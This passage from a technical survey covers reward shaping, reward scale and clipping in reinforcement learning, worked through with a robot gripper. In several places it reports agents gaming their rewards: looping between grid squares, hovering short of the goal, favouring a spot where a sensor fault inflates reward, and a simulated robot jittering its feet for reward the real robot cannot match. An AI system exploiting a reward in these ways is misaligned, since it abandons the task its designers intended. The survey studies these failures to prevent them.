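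*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) with the remedy for action-dependent potentials, which is to add the potential back to the action values when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion method also used action-dependent potentials. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), it preserves the best choice for the first action of an episode but not necessarily for later ones.

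#### Exploration bonuses

Intrinsic motivation is extra reward for behaviour that is useful in many tasks, such as visiting unfamiliar states. It helps an agent explore when the base reward is sparse, but it can distract the agent from its task. In one known failure, an agent keeps watching a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

These bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, so they don't fit a potential that depends only on the current state. Forbes and colleagues included them by relaxing the terminal-state condition. The final potential can be nonzero as long as the terms left over from the telescoping sum do not depend, on average, on the action the agent is choosing.

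Their method pays the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, after adjusting for discounting. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the last step is N − 1, the final correction is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

With the correction, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is zero for every episode. The agent can still follow the bonuses early in training, before the critic's value estimates account for the correction.

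The correction can be large. If the gripper receives a bonus of 0.01 at each of the first 199 steps, the bonuses add up to only 1.99 before discounting, but the correction on step 200 is −6.39, more than six times the success bonus. Forbes and colleagues warn that an agent may temporarily learn to avoid the states it reaches late in an episode, which are often the ones it most needs to explore. They therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus at each step, so the final correction is close to zero on average.

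The test task was a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. With the largest exploration bonus, the version with the average subtracted learned the task after 1.26 million steps, while the ordinary bonus took 6.07 million. It also finished each episode in about 51 steps instead of 62. The same method without the subtraction did not learn the task, and neither did an agent with no bonus. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary version learned slightly faster, in 1.46 million steps instead of 1.67 million.

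The method requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Otherwise, the agent's current action could change bonuses it had already received, and the leftover terms would again depend on its choices. This rules out empowerment bonuses, which measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalizes the method so that the designer can spread the subtraction over the episode instead of doing it all at the final step. The designer must subtract each bonus in full by the end of the episode, and never before the agent has received it.

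## What shaping does during learning

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, not that the arm will find that policy sooner or at all. For example, one method that Forbes and colleagues tested preserves the optimal policy, but the agent trained with it never learned the key-and-door task.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate of each action value Q(s, a) and update it after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on these algorithms as changing their initial estimates.

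Take two learners. The first starts with every estimate at zero and receives the shaping reward. The second receives no shaping, but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. After a move from s to s′ with base reward r, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) in the old state and by Φ(s′) in the new one, so its error is

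r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two errors are equal, so both learners make the same correction. Their estimates still differ by exactly the potential, so the same argument applies at every later step.

With Φ = −d/0.50, the first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.0496 when the gripper takes its first full step towards the target. The second learner's estimate before the step is −1, and its discounted estimate after the step is 0.99 × (−0.96) = −0.9504, an increase of the same 0.0496. Both learners choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. Wiewiora notes that almost all common selection rules meet this condition.

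A learner with enough experience corrects any initial estimate, but correcting a bad one can take a very long time. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are high and the dynamics are predictable, the time grows only polynomially, because each disappointing result lowers an estimate, which leads the learner to try something new. Even a constant potential of 1, which contains no information about the target, has this effect. It subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each step that does not end the episode.

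The ideal potential is the value function of the optimal policy. For the gripper, this potential is 0.794 at the start and 1 at 0.04 m from the target. A full step towards the target earns a shaping reward of zero, standing still about −0.008, and a full step away about −0.016, so a learner could choose well by considering only the next reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that used this property on real hardware by setting the discount factor to zero. The project had to raise the discount factor again when the value function was too inaccurate.

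Shaping with a perfect potential can fail if the learner's initial action-value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested such a potential with a table-based learner on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 1 or −1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions had the same estimate as the best ones. Starting the estimates 0.01 away from zero broke the tie.

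#### What changes with a neural network

When value estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing them to the potential and leaving the rewards unchanged. This is harder with a neural network, because its weights start at random and each update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Shaping supplies the potential from outside the network, so the critic has to learn only the difference V − Φ between the true value and the potential. Learning this difference is easier than learning V if the potential resembles the true value, but it can be harder if the potential is complicated.

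Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that once the critic has learned V − Φ exactly, the errors that adjust the policy are the same as without shaping. Shaping therefore helps while the critic is still wrong. If an untrained critic outputs zero everywhere, the sparse reward gives an error of zero for every action at the start of the worked example, while shaping with −d/0.50 gives 0.0496 for a step forward, 0.0100 for standing still and −0.0296 for a step back. As the critic improves, these errors approach the true advantages of 0, −0.008 and −0.016.

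### Progress that earns a negative reward

Early in training, the sign of a shaping reward matters as well as its size. Suppose every action's value estimate starts at zero and the base reward is zero. The first attempt at an action raises its estimate if the shaping reward is positive and lowers it if negative. After a negative reward, even the best action looks worse than untried actions.

Potential-based shaping can produce a negative reward for progress. If the potential rises from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ + δ) − Φ. As Müller and Kudenko show, this is negative whenever

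δ < (1 − γ)Φ/γ.

At Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the potential must rise by more than about 0.009 per step for the shaping reward to be positive. With Φ = 1 − d/0.50, the gripper's full step raises the potential by 0.04, so the reward is positive. If the gripper slows to 4 mm per step for a careful approach, the potential rises by only 0.008, and the reward is negative even though the gripper is moving towards the target.

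A faster controller has the same problem when the gripper moves at full speed. Suppose the controller runs 20 times faster, so the gripper moves at most 0.001 m per step and the potential changes by at most 0.002. The table shows the shaping reward for each move at γ = 0.99.

| Potential | Distance | Step forward | Stand still | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − d/0.50 | 0.45 m | 0.0010 | −0.0010 | −0.0030 |
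| 1 − d/0.50 | 0.05 m | −0.0070 | −0.0090 | −0.0110 |
| −d/0.50 | 0.45 m | 0.0110 | 0.0090 | 0.0070 |
| −d/0.50 | 0.05 m | 0.0030 | 0.0010 | −0.0010 |

In every row, stepping forward earns about 0.002 more than standing still, so the actions are ranked correctly. But with the positive potential, every forward step earns negative reward once the gripper is within about 0.40 m of the target. With the negative potential, backing away earns positive reward beyond about 0.10 m.

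The designer can avoid this by changing the discount factor along with the controller. Twenty steps now take as long as one did before, so the matching factor is 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.9995. The limit at Φ = 0.9 then falls to about 0.0005, well below the progress of 0.002. Keeping the old factor would also discount the success bonus, which is 480 steps away at the start, to about 0.008.

Multiplying the potential by a constant does not help, because it increases the progress and the limit equally. Müller and Kudenko use an exponential potential, which raises a fixed base to the power of the original potential. With the base of 32 from their experiments, any progress above about 0.003 earns a positive reward, whatever the current potential. This limit is a third of the linear one at Φ = 0.9, but the fast controller would need a base above about 150. The exponential form also weakens the signal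 far from the target. If the designer scales the new potential to a maximum of 1, the ordinary gripper's first step earns about 0.004 instead of 0.04.

#### Shifting the potential

A base reward at every step can also give the first attempts the wrong sign. If each step costs 1, a shaping reward of 0.04 for progress still leaves a total of −0.96. Müller and Kudenko propose correcting this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

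Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

This method adds b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward on every step that does not end the episode. Here Q₀ is the initial estimate and r is the usual base reward per step. The first attempt at an action then raises its estimate exactly when the original shaping reward is positive.

In the worked example, r is zero, so if Q₀ is also zero, the recommended shift is zero and the small-progress problem remains. The two potentials in the table differ by a constant of 1, and switching between them only moves the wrong signs from one end of the workspace to the other. A constant halfway between them lowers the largest limit to about 0.005, which is still too high for the fast controller.

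With a base reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the recommended b is 1, so the constant is −100. Non-terminal steps then earn about zero plus their shaping reward. But terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so any step that ends the episode earns about 100 extra, whether the gripper succeeds or crashes. The discounted total still ranks the policies correctly, but a half-trained critic assigns a very high value to the first crash. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

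Their experiments show both the benefit and this drawback. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, they tried several shifts for each of three initial estimates, and only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the matching shift sped up learning, but runs either converged very quickly or not at all. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the algorithm treated the time limit as a termination and gave the large final reward there.

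They also trained neural networks on two standard control problems, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, training with shifts of zero or below worked better than training without shaping, while training with positive shifts failed almost completely. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until a car reaches a hilltop, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. These results match the formula, although the networks' initial estimates were only roughly known.

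Jeon and colleagues used a simpler remedy for a simulated humanoid, removing γ from the shaping reward but keeping it in the rest of the algorithm. Any progress then earns a positive reward, and standing still earns zero. They report that training became much faster and more stable, but acknowledge that the change technically gives up the guarantee. If the success bonus is small, the optimal policy can then differ from the intended one, as in the earlier example of a risky last move.

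### Straight-line and shortest-path distance

A potential that has the right sign in open space can still lead the arm into an obstacle. With Φ = −d/0.50, the ten sideways steps past the plate in the earlier example give a total shaping reward of about −0.22 before discounting. The gripper recovers this loss after it rounds the edge, but an untrained critic cannot predict the recovery. If d is instead the length of the shortest collision-free path, the first sideways step gives a shaping reward of about +0.048.

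Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two kinds of distance in 160 training runs, with the main comparisons and statistical tests fixed in advance. Their agent had to cross a 9×9 grid to the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single gap lay across the grid, in a new position each episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 window of nearby squares. Everything except the reward and the window stayed the same, and each combination had ten runs of three million steps.

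The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, from 0 to 1.

| Task and window | Sparse | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both windows. Its advantage over the sparse reward was borderline with the larger window (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential showed no detectable benefit over the sparse reward in any of the four settings, and it was significantly worse in the setting with a wall and the smaller window.

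The sparse agents' main difficulty was finding the gap. When trained sparse agents with the 7×7 window ran out of time, they had not yet crossed the lava line in 88% of episodes. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the gap, so it indicates where the gap is. In the wall task, sparse agents succeeded almost every time by the end, which left little room for shaping to improve their success rate.

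Earlier studies also favoured distances that account for obstacles, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that most did not use the exact potential-based form. In one of these studies, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), drones flying at 9 m/s succeeded in 44% of flights with a shortest-path reward and in none with a straight-line reward.

#### More deaths early in training

Over the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 window, agents died in lava in 22.5% of episodes with the sparse reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 window, the rates were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

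The zero potential at terminal states explains part of this. As with the gripper's collision, a step into lava gives the agent all the remaining shaping reward at once. Halfway to the goal, that is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, but an untrained critic's estimates do not yet include the later rewards. Both potentials are zero at terminal states, so the death rate is probably higher under the straight-line one because it also rises straight across the lava.

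Lowering the potential next to lava did not help, and the early death rate was 0.563. The agent loses reward when it enters a square beside the lava, but it regains that reward if it steps into the lava, because the potential returns to zero. The lower potential also covers the squares around the gap, which the agent must pass through.

#### Loops

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus, based on straight-line distance, learned either task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever earns about 2 after discounting, more than the maximum for reaching the goal. The bicycle failure of 1998 also occurs with a modern algorithm. These agents had the lowest early death rate in the lava task, 0.077, so a low failure rate during training does not by itself show that a reward is good.

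Loops also appeared under a reward that satisfies the theorem. In the wall task with the smaller window, all ten sparse runs learned, but three of the ten shortest-path runs never did. In those three, episodes that timed out collected about 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. The small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still seemed a likely cause.

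Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, so that the robot loses reward by standing still. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average success rate was 0.61, compared with 0.94 for the sparse reward. The per-step reward alone therefore does not explain the loops. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small window, or that the algorithm's automatic reward rescaling may interfere, but tested neither. They chose this experiment after seeing the loops, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

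#### From grids to arms

A grid makes it easier to isolate the effect of a reward, because training takes little enough compute for ten runs per setting and a computer can find the exact shortest path almost instantly. One failure is enough to show that a reward with the right optimal policy can still prevent learning, and this reasoning isn't specific to grids. The link between early deaths and the terminal potential also applies to any arm whose episodes end on collision. With Φ = −d/0.50, a collision at 0.26 m earns the gripper 0.52, while a full step forward earns about 0.045.

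The size of these effects may differ greatly for an arm. On the grid, the start is 12 moves from the goal, so one move of progress changes the shortest-path potential by about 0.083. The signs are wrong only for changes below 0.010, so the small-progress problem cannot appear in this experiment. An arm in simulation usually receives its full position as input, unlike the grid agent, whose narrow view and lack of memory may have contributed to the loops.

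The shortest path is also much harder to compute for an arm. The grid has 81 squares including its border, but dividing the range of each of seven joints into only ten positions gives ten million configurations, and the designer must check each one for collisions along the whole arm. The shortest path for the gripper alone is easier to find, but the elbow may not fit through an opening that the gripper can pass through.

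### Earlier evidence from robots

Jeon and colleagues ran one of the first comparisons of shaping methods on a complex robot, training a simulated humanoid to run by controlling ten leg joints. The base reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and falls. They added three shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and leg symmetry, either directly at each step or as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

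The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its final returns varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the base reward alone. It was also much easier to tune. Changing the weight of a shaping term from a tenth to ten times its usual value had little effect on the potential-based runs, while large weights on the direct terms made the robot run worse.

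The height term, which had a target of 0.60 m, shows the difference most clearly. Robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 m, while those with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 m, apparently because a taller posture earned more of the base reward. Still, both forms of shaping corrected the inward-turned legs of robots trained on the base reward alone. A potential can change the policy that training produces even if it does not change the optimal one, because training rarely reaches the optimum.

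#### Hindsight experience replay

An older result on robot arms seems to count against using shaping at all. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place a box. Their method stores each attempt a second time with the object's final position as the target, so even a failed attempt provides an example of success. With a sparse reward, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly using this method and none without it.

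Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with several simple distance rewards, including closeness rewards and plain differences in distance. The arm learned none of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. They suggest two reasons. The shaped rewards measured something different from success, which depended only on whether the object ended near enough to the target. The rewards also penalized early mistakes, and in some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

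Early in training, avoiding the box can earn more reward than pushing it. Suppose the reward is −d², where d is the box's distance from its target, and an untrained arm pushes the box 0.05 m in a random direction. The average squared distance rises by 0.05², or 0.0025 m², wherever the box starts, so the push lowers the reward on average, while leaving the box alone does not. Using −d² as a potential does not remove this immediate loss, although an accurate critic would offset it with the value of later corrections.

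The experiment shows that the distance from an object to its target gives poor guidance before the arm can control the object. Many later dense rewards for manipulation also include terms for reaching and grasping. The experiment does not show that potential-based shaping fails on robot arms, because the distance rewards replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, and the difference rewards omitted γ.

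### Manipulation comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on robot arms mostly favour shaping, with the largest gains where the sparse reward alone rarely leads to success. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on eight simulated tasks, for up to a million steps each. They compared a sparse reward, the simulator's hand-designed dense reward, and the sparse reward plus a potential that a network computed from camera images. The arm solved a few tasks, such as closing a window, with the sparse reward alone. It solved most of the others only with the dense or shaped reward, and did not solve the assembly task with any of the three. The guarantee that shaping with a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not strictly hold here, because two different states can look the same in the images, although the two cameras usually showed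 the whole scene.

In Müller and Kudenko's 2026 experiments with a vision-language model, sparse runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the optimal policy, while many others never reached it and learned nothing. In the door-opening test with artificial errors, the potential clearly sped up learning only when the labels were at least 60% accurate, and greater accuracy helped further. But even with every label wrong, the potential-based runs eventually did better than the sparse ones. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential still made the arm explore more.

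In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared shaped and sparse rewards on a real Franka arm. They learned a potential from five demonstrations of each task and gave the policy some demonstrations to start from. After 20 minutes of training, the shaped policy opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 test attempts at each task, while the sparse policy failed every attempt. After an hour, the sparse policy inserted the peg in 8 of 20 attempts but still could not open the box. On a longer task, unscrewing a light bulb, the shaped policy succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and the sparse policy in none.

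Xu and colleagues raise an objection to ordinary potential-based shaping similar to that of Cipollone and colleagues. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment receives almost the same total shaping as one that never grasps it. This can destabilize training, because the critic has trouble learning that the grasp was useful. They therefore add a second potential that, like the closest-approach bonus, depends on the best progress so far and does not fall when the object drops. If this potential returns to zero when the episode ends, as the guarantee requires, it only delays the penalty for the drop. The results on the real arm do not separate the effect of the second potential from that of the basic one.

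Shaping adds less when the policy can already do part of the task. The simulation experiments in *Robo-Dopamine* started from pre-trained vision-language-action models. Across ten tasks, the final success rate was 79.9% with a sparse reward and 81.0% with shaping. Policies trained with shaping needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate, while those trained with the sparse reward needed 560. The gap in success rate was much larger on real arms, at 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% with a sparse reward, but the sparse baseline there used a different training method. *DenseReward* (2026) also started from a pre-trained model and added a learned progress signal, not necessarily potential-based, to the simulator's success reward. Its results were similar to or better than those with the success reward alone.

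## Reward scale and bounds

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged at any reward scale, but a neural network may learn well at one scale and badly at another. Large rewards also make faults more harmful, because one wrong reading can outweigh a whole episode of useful work. Designers therefore limit rewards, but they use "bounded" for three different limits, which allow very different totals.

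### Three meanings of "bounded"

A cap on each step's reward limits what the arm can earn in one step, but not how often it can earn it. If the cap is c, the return can still reach

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

which is 100 times the cap at a discount factor of 0.99. The closeness reward 1 − tanh(10d) never exceeds 1 per step, yet it can add up to 100 to the return, or about 87 within the 200-step limit.

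A cap on the return limits the total reward for an episode. A success bonus that ends the episode is capped because the arm can receive it only once. The closest-approach bonus is also capped.

If the potential Φ always stays between −P and P, the discounted shaping rewards telescope to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is at most γᵀP + P in magnitude. Shaping can therefore add at most 2P to the return, however long the episode lasts. For Φ = −d/0.50 and a gripper that stays within 0.50 m of the target, P is 1.

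### How much a fault can pay

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that a sensor error or software bug may give an agent the maximum reward in a state whose true reward is small, and the agent may then prefer that state. The three limits differ in how much reward such an error can produce.

Suppose a shiny bracket stands 0.30 m from the target, and whenever the gripper is beside the bracket, the camera reports that the target is 0.1 mm away. A separate switch detects success, so the false reading does not end the episode. Once the gripper is at the bracket, it can stay there forever or travel the remaining 14 steps to the target.

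| Step reward | Success bonus | Stay at the bracket | Go on and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Potential-based, Φ = −d/0.50 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Closeness, 1 − tanh(10d) | 100 | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| Closeness, 1/d | 100 | 1,000,000 | 191 |

With a step reward of 1 − tanh(10d), a terminal bonus of 100 is enough when the camera works, but the bonus must exceed about 112 with this fault. The step reward 1/d has no upper bound, so the false reading gives a reward of 10,000 per step, and the bonus would have to exceed 1.1 million.

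The fault also affects the potential-based reward. The gripper receives 0.64 on arriving at the bracket, instead of about 0.05, because the potential appears to jump almost to zero. But it receives nothing for staying there, and it loses 0.55 on the next step towards the target. A camera that always misreads the same place gives that place a different potential, which the theorem allows.

This protection requires the program to use the same distance reading when the gripper enters a state and when it leaves. If the program measures again on departure, a flickering sensor could show the gripper at the target on every arrival and at the starting distance on every departure. Each step would then earn a reward of 1, and the total could reach 100 instead of 2.

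Faults in the base reward still matter. If the success switch misfires at a spot ten steps from the start, the arm earns 0.914 there and 0.794 at the real target, so the reward favors the faulty spot.

Simulator faults can also inflate rewards. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a policy that earned high simulated rewards by rapidly jittering a robot's feet, which the physical robot could not reproduce. For a simulated cube-picking task, *GS-Playground* (2026) clips the weighted sum of the reward terms to between −10,000 and 10,000. It also ends the episode if a position or velocity is no longer a valid number, because ordinary clipping functions don't catch this error. The largest weight listed for any one term is 20, so the clip affects only steps with serious errors. Even then, one faulty step at the upper limit would give as much reward as hundreds of normal steps.

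### Why scale matters to a learned controller

Multiplying every reward by 80 would not affect an ideal controller, but it may change how a trained arm behaves, because the arm's behaviour depends on an imperfect critic, the size of the training updates and, in some algorithms, a separate reward for randomness.

If the success bonus rises from 1 to 80 while the progress reward stays at 0.04 per step, the critic's estimates near the target will be close to 80. A 1% error is then 0.8, equal to 20 steps of progress. With a bonus of 1, a 1% error is 0.01, or a quarter of one step's progress. Multiplying the progress reward by 80 as well would restore that ratio, so the problem comes from the size of the bonus relative to the progress reward.

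*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied a similar problem in arms that learn small corrections to an existing policy. The critic was barely sensitive to these corrections. On a peg-insertion task, normalising the signals inside the critic roughly doubled this sensitivity, and the arm learned more efficiently.

#### The size of the updates

The usual critic loss is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and its target, so multiplying every reward by c multiplies the loss by c², as *POISE* (2026) notes. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) found that updates to the network's last layer grow in proportion to the targets, while updates to the lower layers grow with their square. Multiplying the rewards by 80 therefore makes the updates to the lower layers 6,400 times as large.

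Modern optimisers remove part of the effect of reward scale. Adam, the most common one, divides each update by a running estimate of its usual size, which seems to cancel much of the difference in scale, according to *Return-based Scaling* (2021).

A rare large target is harder to handle. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to output integers up to 1,023, but set the target to 65,535 on every thousandth example. Ordinary gradient descent worked best with a step size so small that the network learned almost nothing between the large targets. RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales updates much as Adam does, gave very similar results. A success bonus of 80 that arrives after thousands of small step rewards creates the same difficulty.

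#### The weight of an entropy bonus

Some algorithms also reward the policy for choosing its actions at random, so that it keeps exploring. Soft actor-critic adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, to the reward at each step. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that when rewards were small, the policy became almost uniformly random and performed much worse. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) explains that the entropy term's effect depends on the ratio of α to the reward scale.

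At the start of the worked example, a step forward is worth about 0.008 more than standing still. With α = 0.2, the best policy for the combined objective is only about 4% more likely to step forward than to stand still, if we ignore the effect of entropy on later values. With a bonus of 100, it is about 53 times as likely to step forward. A designer who rescales the rewards must therefore rescale α by the same factor, or let the algorithm adjust α to keep the entropy at a chosen level.

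The entropy bonus is also a step reward, so it can make hovering yield a higher return than finishing. If the entropy stays at 1, an α of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the reward at each step. By the hovering condition, finishing is then worthwhile only if the success bonus exceeds 20, even without a closeness reward. For continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative, in which case the bonus acts as a time penalty.

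### Two reward versions in Meta-World

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, has had two sets of rewards under the same name. In the old version, the reward for picking up and placing an object starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success. In the new version, every task's reward is between 0 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum return is about 120,000 for the old pick-and-place reward and 1,000 for the new rewards.

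The maintainers replaced the old rewards without documenting the change, so researchers compared results from experiments that used different rewards. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained several algorithms on both versions, with ten runs each. The table gives the success rates for three network designs that share information between tasks in different ways.

| Algorithm | 10 tasks, old | 10 tasks, new | 50 tasks, old | 50 tasks, new |
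|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% | 60.6% | 65.8% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% | 18.6% | 58.4% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 65.3% |

A replication table in the same paper lists 72.0% for MOORE on 50 tasks with the new rewards, so the last column is less certain than it looks. Multi-task soft actor-critic and PCGrad, which resolves conflicts between the updates for different tasks, also did better with the new rewards. With the old rewards, PCGrad scored 70.5% on 10 tasks and 45.8% on 50.

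Comparing methods that used different versions of the rewards had distorted published rankings. On 10 tasks, MOORE appeared to beat Soft Modularization by 88.7% to 71.8%, but MOORE had used the new rewards and Soft Modularization the old ones. When both used the new rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the critic. With multi-task soft actor-critic, the new rewards gave a much lower critic loss and a higher success rate. The loss fell partly because smaller rewards produce smaller squared errors, so the success rate is the stronger evidence.

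McLean and colleagues also tested the change on two meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², which train a policy to adapt quickly to tasks it has not seen. They found no statistical difference between MAML with the old rewards, MAML with the new ones, and RL² with the new ones. They suggest this is because both methods estimated values with a linear formula refitted to each batch of data, instead of a critic trained by gradient descent. RL² with the old rewards did much worse. Its policy receives past rewards as an input, so it had to process the large raw numbers directly.

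The formulas changed along with the scale, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. The designers had adapted most of the old rewards from a single sequence of reaching, grasping and lifting, and on some tasks no amount of training with them gave a high success rate. The new rewards are mostly written separately for each task and combine conditions that each score between 0 and 1. They also depend only on the current state, whereas the old ones required tracking whether the gripper had already closed.

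The appendix describes a cleaner test of scale, in which the designers multiplied the new rewards by 10, raising the maximum per step from 1 to 10. Training with PPO, a widely used algorithm, then worked significantly better. The paper gives no figures for this improvement and does not explain it, but the result suggests that rewards can also be too small.

### Scaling and clipping

Dividing all rewards by 100 keeps the ranking of policies, but clipping, which replaces any reward above a limit with the limit itself, may change it. Suppose the gripper receives 1 − tanh(10d) at each step and 100 for success, and the training program clips rewards at 10. Clipping leaves the step rewards unchanged but reduces the bonus to 10, far below the hovering threshold of 62 at 0.04 m, so the arm earns more by hovering there than by finishing. Dividing every reward by 10 would also reduce the bonus to 10,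 but it would lower the threshold to 6.2, so finishing would still earn more.

Clipping became common through DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns the same reward as eating a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts, while one trained on the real scores learned to hunt them. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every reward is larger than 1, an agent trained with clipping maximises how often it is rewarded instead of its total score.

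Clipping rewards sometimes improves performance. In Time Pilot, the agent with unclipped rewards rushed to shoot a valuable mothership and advance to the next level, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at everything and scored more in the long run. This benefit depends on the game, so a designer cannot rely on it.

Clipping also breaks potential-based shaping. Take the potential Φ = −40d, under which a full step of 0.02 m changes the potential by 0.8, and clip the shaping reward to between −0.5 and 0.5. A gripper at 0.04 m can retreat by one full step and return in two half-steps:

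| Move | Shaping before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m to 0.06 m | −0.776 | −0.5 |
| 0.06 m to 0.05 m | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| 0.05 m to 0.04 m | 0.416 | 0.416 |

Clipping the shaping reward reduces the penalty when the robot retreats quickly but not the reward when it returns slowly. Repeating this loop forever earns about 10.9, while finishing at once earns 1.5 with a success bonus of 1. The designer can avoid the problem by clipping the potential instead, because a clipped potential is still a valid potential.

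If a clip is there only to catch faults, its limit should be above every reward the arm can legitimately earn.

### Normalising rewards during training

Designers rarely know in advance how large the returns will be, so many programs estimate a suitable scale during training. The simplest method divides by a running standard deviation, often after subtracting a running mean.

Subtracting the mean reward adds a constant to every step, which is risky when success ends the episode. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales rewards without centring them.

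The running estimates also change as the arm improves, which *K-Score* (2026) identifies as a weakness of this method. Before the gripper's first success, returns may vary by only 0.05, so the normalised bonus is 20. Later, when about half the episodes succeed, returns may vary by 0.4, and the same bonus normalises to 2.5. The critic then has to relearn its value estimates even though the task has not changed.

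#### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with PopArt, which normalises the critic's targets instead of the rewards. Whenever the estimated mean μ and standard deviation σ change, PopArt adjusts the weights W and offset b of the critic's last layer to compensate:

W_new = (σ/σ_new)W and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

The critic's estimates in the original units therefore stay exactly the same. Subtracting a mean is safe here because the program adds it back before using the estimates.

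Across 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards, the typical size of the updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt without clipping reduced it to less than two. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports a later experiment that trained one agent on all the games together. Agents that used neither clipping nor PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games.

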